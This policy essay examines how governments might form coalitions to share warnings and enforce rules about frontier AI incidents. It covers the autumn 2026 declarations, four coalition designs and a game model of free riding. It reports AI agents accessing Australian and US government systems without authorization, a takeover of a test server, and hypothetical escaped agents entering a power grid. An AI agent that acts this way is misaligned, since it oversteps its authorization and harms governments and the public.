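A 2006 US law could already help with some AI cases. It lets the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, share confidential files with foreign agencies and gather evidence for them in cases of deception. An Australian or British regulator that suspected an American developer of lying about its safeguards could ask for that help. But the commission can refuse, and the law expires in September 2027 unless Congress renews it.

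### When the company belongs to the strongest ally

All these tools are hardest to use when the company at fault is American, because the United States is the strongest member of any coalition allies might form. Australia faced this problem in June 2026, when an OpenAI agent got into a government portal for health insurance statistics and accessed public and non-public files, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Faces Another 'Rogue' Agent Incident* (2026). Hall noted in *OpenAI’s agent hacking Australia is a warning for governments everywhere* that it appears to be the first case of its kind. OpenAI said it had found no evidence of access to patient records, Compton reported in *Australian prime minister says OpenAI agent accessed government health website* (2026).

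The Australian government learned of the breach almost three months after it happened. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made it public on 23 September and called it "obviously unacceptable", and a task force began to investigate. *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026) reports that OpenAI apologised six days later and admitted that it should have told Australia sooner. The company also offered to help Australia develop practical ways of handling such incidents. OpenAI, which sells to Australians, thus responded to public naming faster than a hostile state usually does, though the apology required little of it.

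Australia had few further options. It could not sensibly hold the United States responsible under international law, because OpenAI is a private company and there is no public sign that the US government knew about the intrusion in June. Australia regards due diligence as a binding duty, but the United States does not. Retorsion, meaning lawful but unfriendly retaliation, would have made little sense against a country whose intelligence and submarines Australia needs. Australian police could investigate, but they would have trouble finding anyone who had intended the break-in.

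Larger allies have more power over American companies but also risk retaliation. In December 2025 the EU fined Elon Musk's social network X €120 million under its law on online platforms. The same month, the United States barred Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner who had championed that law, from entering the country. A 2023 EU law lets the bloc answer economic coercion with countermeasures, and Dias cites it as a rare law that mentions them explicitly. Using it to defend a fine on an AI company would turn a dispute with one company into a trade conflict with the country whose models Europe relies on.

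An ally may do better to look for people inside the United States who want the same thing. CBS News' *OpenAI reveals its agents accessed some U.S. government website data* reported that OpenAI's agents also accessed data on American government websites, so American agencies have their own reasons to want better controls. California's complaint mentions attacks on "foreign government databases storing sensitive health information", which seems to refer to Australia. The Australian government owns its portal's records and could offer them to Bonta's office as evidence, without a secret report or Washington's permission. It would have to weigh the risk of annoying the White House, which might see this as a foreign government taking sides against an American company.

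Allies can also set terms before anything goes wrong. Governments choose which AI services they buy, and most large developers want public contracts. Australia could require its suppliers to report any intrusion by their agents within 72 hours, keep the logs, accept the jurisdiction of Australian courts and pay a fixed sum if they report late. These would be ordinary contract terms, so a court could enforce them without deciding what international law requires or whether an AI agent can intend a crime. A developer might give up one small country's contract rather than accept these terms, but refusing would cost it much more if Britain, Canada, Japan and the EU required them too.

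## Who joins a coalition and what holds it together

Contract terms, incident alerts, accusations and sanctions are all stronger when several governments back them together. Each depends on having members who hold useful information or leverage and who do their share. Governments formed several groups in the autumn of 2026, and their memberships overlap surprisingly little.

### What governments signed in autumn 2026

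Leaders and ministers from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission issued *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The Finnish president's office published it on 21 September, the week that leaders gathered for the UN General Assembly. The signatories at launch included Australia, Canada, Germany, Kenya, the Netherlands, Singapore and South Africa, but not the United States, China, Britain, France or Japan. A day later, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) put the number of countries at 21.

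The signatories wanted companies to accept mandatory testing before deployment and give independent evaluators enough access. They wanted governments to coordinate standards and develop "shared reporting of serious safety incidents". They also asked UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". Such an institution would give governments an agreed trigger for meeting, which they now lack. But the signatories did not say who would tell the institution that a model had crossed a threshold. For most frontier models, it would have to be an American company or the US government.

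At the same assembly, President Trump rejected global control of AI. He repeated his opposition to global rules at a summit of Pacific countries in Shenzhen on 19 November, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The heads of major AI companies, however, urged the UN to set controls, as ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) reported.

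A different group signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) listed Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. By the next day, the list in the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) also included Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone. Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral AI signed too. The United States, China, Google and Meta were on neither list. The Dutch copy and the French presidency's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) name verification as an urgent priority but the Canadian copy does not, so the wording was apparently still changing as governments signed.

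The Paris text goes further on sharing information than the September one. Its signatories called rapid alert systems essential. They saw value in classifying incidents the same way and in sharing timely information on serious cyber and AI control incidents, as well as on "material precursor signals of serious harm". That phrase would probably cover the takeover of OpenAI's test server in early July.

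The Paris Call's commitment on alerts is weak. The signatories only "recognize the value" of better reporting arrangements and of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". They set no deadline for an alert and named nobody to receive one. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA said the Call lacks teeth. The criticism is fair for the section on alerts, but two other promises are more concrete. Developers committed to building ways to shut down their models, including during training and internal use, and policymakers committed to offering whistleblowers confidential channels.

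The United States was meanwhile assembling its own group. In mid-November it signed the San Francisco Declaration with Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates (Combs, 2026, *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*). The declaration is part of Pax Silica, the American-led effort to secure AI supply chains. According to the Ukrainian site InternetUA, which summarised a Financial Times report, members agreed to better protect AI technologies whose theft or illegal transfer could give another state a military or intelligence advantage. Jacob Helberg, a US under secretary of state, said the agreement would also make it easier to exchange information about weak points in supply chains. The declaration would plausibly cover stolen model weights, but probably not a dangerous test result or a runaway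 agent.

Only Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway were on both the launch list of the Call for Control and the Paris list of 10 November. None of those five was among the first ten to sign in San Francisco, though Helberg expected the Netherlands to sign within days. An official planning a joint response therefore cannot rely on just one of these lists to decide whom to contact.

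On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight, Al Jazeera reported. A year could be enough for a narrow treaty on warnings, since governments wrote the convention on notification of nuclear accidents within months of Chernobyl, but it is probably too short to create an inspectorate. President Eisenhower proposed what became the International Atomic Energy Agency in 1953, and it was founded in 1957.

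### Four possible coalitions

| Design | Information | Speed | Leverage | Legitimacy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inner group led by the United States | The most: results for unreleased models, company reports, American intelligence | Hours, if Washington agrees to share | High: chips, cloud services, sanctions | Low among countries left out |
| Middle powers without the United States | Tests of public models, reports to the EU, members' own intelligence | Quick between a few agencies, slower if all must agree | Moderate: markets, public contracts, chip-making equipment | Moderate, and higher if poorer countries can join |
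| Broad body under the UN | Mostly public or volunteered | Slow to make decisions, but able to circulate a warning quickly | Low when a major power objects | Highest |
| Limited exchange that includes China | Little, but some of it unavailable elsewhere | Minutes, if both sides answer | Low over each other, high over everyone else if they agree | Doubtful if two powers decide for the rest |

A US-led group would have the best information and the most leverage. *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* (Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2024), an essay for Stanford's Hoover Institution, makes a detailed case for one. Its co-authors include Philip Zelikow, a former American diplomat, and Eric Schmidt, who once ran Google. They worry most about surprise, because a hostile state may build models in ways "quite different" from any private company's, and tests of commercial products would not reveal what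 that state can do. They also want governments to prepare for losing control of a highly capable model.

Zelikow and colleagues propose that one or more government institutions work inside and outside the frontier companies, learning from their models while protecting their trade secrets. These institutions would assess threats and guide the development of defences. Some of that work needs classified data, which governments might have to combine with the companies' most advanced models. Few allies have both the cleared staff and the technical skill for this, which is a good reason to start with a small group. Zelikow and colleagues want members that are "ready, willing, and able". They place a larger circle of producers, suppliers and AI safety institutes around this core, and the wider international community beyond that.

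Zelikow and colleagues wanted an agenda for the whole coalition's security, but the American government would be formally responsible for the main threat assessments. Washington's restrictions on foreign testers in June and September 2026 suggest a narrower focus on America's own security, and no such coalition could work if the United States stopped sharing information with it.

Middle powers could protect themselves by building a frontier model together. According to a memo described by Uppsala University (2026), mid-sized economies that adopt foreign systems depend on suppliers who can withhold the best capabilities, while those that limit adoption may fall irreversibly behind in their economies and defences. The memo proposes that they pool computing power, energy, talent and data to develop competitive models. Members would then hold the test results themselves. But the project would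 probably take years and tens of billions of dollars, so it would not help with the next emergency.

They could start with less effort by pooling information they already have. Britain and Norway took a small step on 12 November, when ministers agreed to explore exchanging knowledge of advanced AI's capabilities and risks. The Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) creates no obligations. Britain's testing skill makes it the obvious centre for a wider group, but its access to unreleased American models depends on the developers' consent and Washington's tolerance, and it would risk that access by forwarding test results to a dozen partners. A group without the United States would therefore do best to share evidence its members collect themselves, such as tests of open models and records of attacks on their own hospitals.

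A UN body would include the countries that the other designs leave out, but it would be bad at keeping secrets. At the illustrative leak rate of 2% per recipient, telling 192 other governments would carry about a 98% chance of at least one leak. Binding sanctions would have to pass the Security Council, where the United States and China both have vetoes. The UN is much better placed to define a serious incident, agree on thresholds and make sure that general warnings reach all member countries.

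### What rivals can safely tell each other

Trump's government has made arrangements with China despite his objection to global rules. On 26 September the two countries agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The White House said a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the next day that they had also agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI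 (AsiaOne, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

The same BigGo report notes that the United States tightened restrictions on selling advanced AI chips to China just before the summit. Rivals can evidently compete over chips and still discuss accidents. Washington and Moscow did the same with nuclear weapons, agreeing in 1971 to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unexplained incident that risked a nuclear detonation.

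An AI incident channel would be most useful when an accident looks like an attack. If AI agents that an American company was testing escaped and entered a Chinese electricity network, Chinese investigators would see a skilled intruder using American servers, and might reasonably suspect the NSA. An early message saying that a test had gone wrong could prevent retaliation. But a government that had launched an attack would also call it an accident, so the message would need to include details that help the Chinese expel the agents, such as server addresses and account names, which an attacker would be much less willing to share.

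Other topics need more care. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) judges topics by whether working together could advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information or give the other side an opportunity to do harm. It concludes that methods for verifying claims about AI, and shared protocols, may be suitable. Both sides gain from a reliable way to check claims, and it need not reveal how to build a better model. Detailed methods for drawing out a model's knowledge of biological weapons, and descriptions of weak safeguards, are less suitable to exchange by the same test.

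American practice also offers a precedent for urgent warnings. Under a 2015 intelligence directive, agencies that learn of a planned killing, serious injury or kidnapping must normally warn the intended victims, including foreigners. American officials said they had warned Iran before the bombing in Kerman in January 2024 and Russia before the attack on a Moscow concert hall that March. Neither country prevented the attack, and Vladimir Putin publicly dismissed Western warnings as blackmail three days before the one in Moscow. A channel can also fail because one side refuses to use it, as in February 2023, when China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after American forces shot down a Chinese balloon.

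Allies would have an interest in what passes through such a channel. If a US warning to China drew on a British report, originator control would require Britain's permission. The United States should also tell affected allies at least as soon as it tells China, or they will question the value of membership.

### Why members would do their share

Even governments that agree on a goal may leave the work to others. Suppose an offender will stop if at least five of eight states cut off its supplies. If it stops, each of the eight gains 10 units, even if it did nothing. A state that acts loses 2 units whether or not the effort succeeds. The last column shows what happens if states that act also receive shared information worth 3 units to each of them.

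| Other states that act | Payoff from not acting | Payoff from acting | Payoff from acting, with information |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 to 3 | 0 | −2 | 1 |
| Exactly 4 | 0 | 8 | 11 |
| 5 or more | 10 | 8 | 11 |

Without the information, the game has two kinds of stable outcome if no state chooses at random. In one, nobody acts, because a state that acted alone would lose 2 units. In the other, exactly five act and three free ride. If one of the five stopped, the effort would fail and that state's payoff would drop from 8 to 0. If one of the three joined, its payoff would drop from 10 to 8. Groups of any other size are unstable because a member could save 2 units by leaving. With six or more members, the effort would still succeed after one left, and with one to four, it fails anyway.

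Eight states can form 56 different groups of five, and every state would rather be one of the three outside, so they could easily still be arguing over who joins when the offender finishes. A coalition of exactly five also fails if any one member fails. If each member puts in its 2 units but has a one in ten chance of failing to deliver, all five deliver only 59% of the time. A sixth member would raise the chance of success to 89%, a gain worth about 3 units to that member, which is more than the 2 it puts in. A seventh state would stay out, because joining would raise the chance only to 97%, a gain worth less than 1 unit to it.

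Information changes a state's choice if only the states that act receive it and it is worth more than a state loses by acting. If the information is worth 3 units, a state does better by acting whatever the others do, so all eight act. If it were worth only 1 unit, acting would still leave a state 1 unit worse off overall, and the two original kinds of outcome would remain.

This assumes that the information exists before anyone contributes. Suppose instead that each contributor supplies information worth half a unit to every other contributor. Once all eight have joined, each receives 3.5 units, so a state that left would give up 3.5 to save 2. But the first state to join would find an empty pool, so it is again stable for no state to join. To get the pool started, someone with a large stock of information has to contribute it first. In frontier AI, that is most likely the United States,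 though Britain could start a smaller pool with its own test results.

The 1987 Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer used a similar incentive. It restricted members' trade in those chemicals with countries that stayed out, so joining gave a country access to a market it would otherwise have lost. Every UN member state eventually joined.

Information is harder to use as a reward than trade, because withholding a warning from non-contributors can leave a hospital exposed. Attackers who take over that hospital's computers may then use them against members of the coalition. Members should therefore send basic warnings to everybody and keep extra benefits for contributors. These could include early access to models, the evidence behind a warning and places in joint investigations. To attract contributors, these benefits would together have to outweigh the burden of contributing.

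The threat to exclude a state must also be believable. If Germany declined to join a round of sanctions, France might quietly pass it the reports anyway, and the incentive to join would disappear. Members also need to see who has contributed, which is easier when a state expels a diplomat than when it promises to watch exports more closely. The eight states in the game are also interchangeable, although in practice an embargo on the machines that print advanced chips would achieve little without the Netherlands. A state whose participation is essential cannot free-ride, and it could ask for better information in return.

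### Objections to blocs and secrecy

China already describes the American-led group as a hostile bloc. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), published in China's official Science and Technology Daily, called the signatories an "exclusive small circle" that was politicising and blockading the AI supply chain. If the Chinese government believes this, it has a reason to build faster and reveal less. American officials would then know less about Chinese models and might assume the worst, as they did about Soviet missiles in the late 1950s.

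The newspaper has an interest in weakening the group, and the race began long before the declaration. But the objection is partly valid for any coalition that combines safety with competition. Zelikow and colleagues wanted allies to "secure democratic advantage" in frontier AI. Beijing would find it hard to tell whether such a group was studying a dangerous capability to defend against it or to use it. Members could reduce Beijing's suspicion by keeping incident alerts separate from decisions about chips, and by publishing the alert group's purpose and rules. They could not remove it entirely, because some of the same intelligence agencies would take part in both the alerts and the chip decisions.

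Countries outside the coalition have a different complaint. Kenya uses much of the same software as Britain and would face the same attackers, but a secret alert among five or ten governments would not reach its hospitals. Kenya might not learn of the danger until a fix was released or an attack occurred. Members can justify withholding the method of attack, since a leak would endanger everyone, including Kenya, but this does not justify withholding a tear-line, a version of the alert with the sensitive details removed. A coalition could require a tear-line for affected outsiders with every secret alert, and require any member that wants to delay it to give a reason and an end date. Kenya's institute already belongs to the international testing network, so it has people who could use such a warning.

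Governments could also use membership to protect their own companies. In late 2023 France, Germany and Italy tried to keep binding rules for the most general models out of the EU's AI Act, partly to protect young European developers such as Mistral AI. A government might similarly delay an alert that would embarrass a national champion, or describe the company's failure as a minor fault. The best protection is to have several independent authorities. After a second Boeing 737 MAX crashed in March 2019, China grounded the aircraft the next day, the EU a day later, and the United States, where Boeing is based, the day after that. Foreign regulators could act first because they had the power to ground the aircraft without American agreement. An AI coalition could copy this by having companies report directly to every member whose systems were affected, so that the home government could add information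 but not delay the report.

A secret coalition is hard to reconcile with democratic control. Voters cannot judge an agreement they have never seen, and governments did not publish the original UKUSA agreement until 2010. Parliamentary committees and inspectors can read secrets on the public's behalf, but each usually sees only its own country's side of an exchange. In 2018 the intelligence oversight bodies of Belgium, Denmark, the Netherlands, Norway and Switzerland warned that cooperation between intelligence services could outgrow national oversight. Originator control can make this worse if an agency treats its own overseers as outsiders who need a foreign partner's permission to read a report.

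Members could fix that last problem by writing rules that count each country's overseers among the approved recipients from the start. They could also let the overseers compare notes on the same exchange, and publish yearly figures for alerts sent, delayed and refused. Information about commercial models can usually be released sooner than information about spies, so members could set a fixed date for reviewing each secret. A parliament could then find out, while the ministers involved were still in office, whether a warning had arrived in time and what they had done with it.
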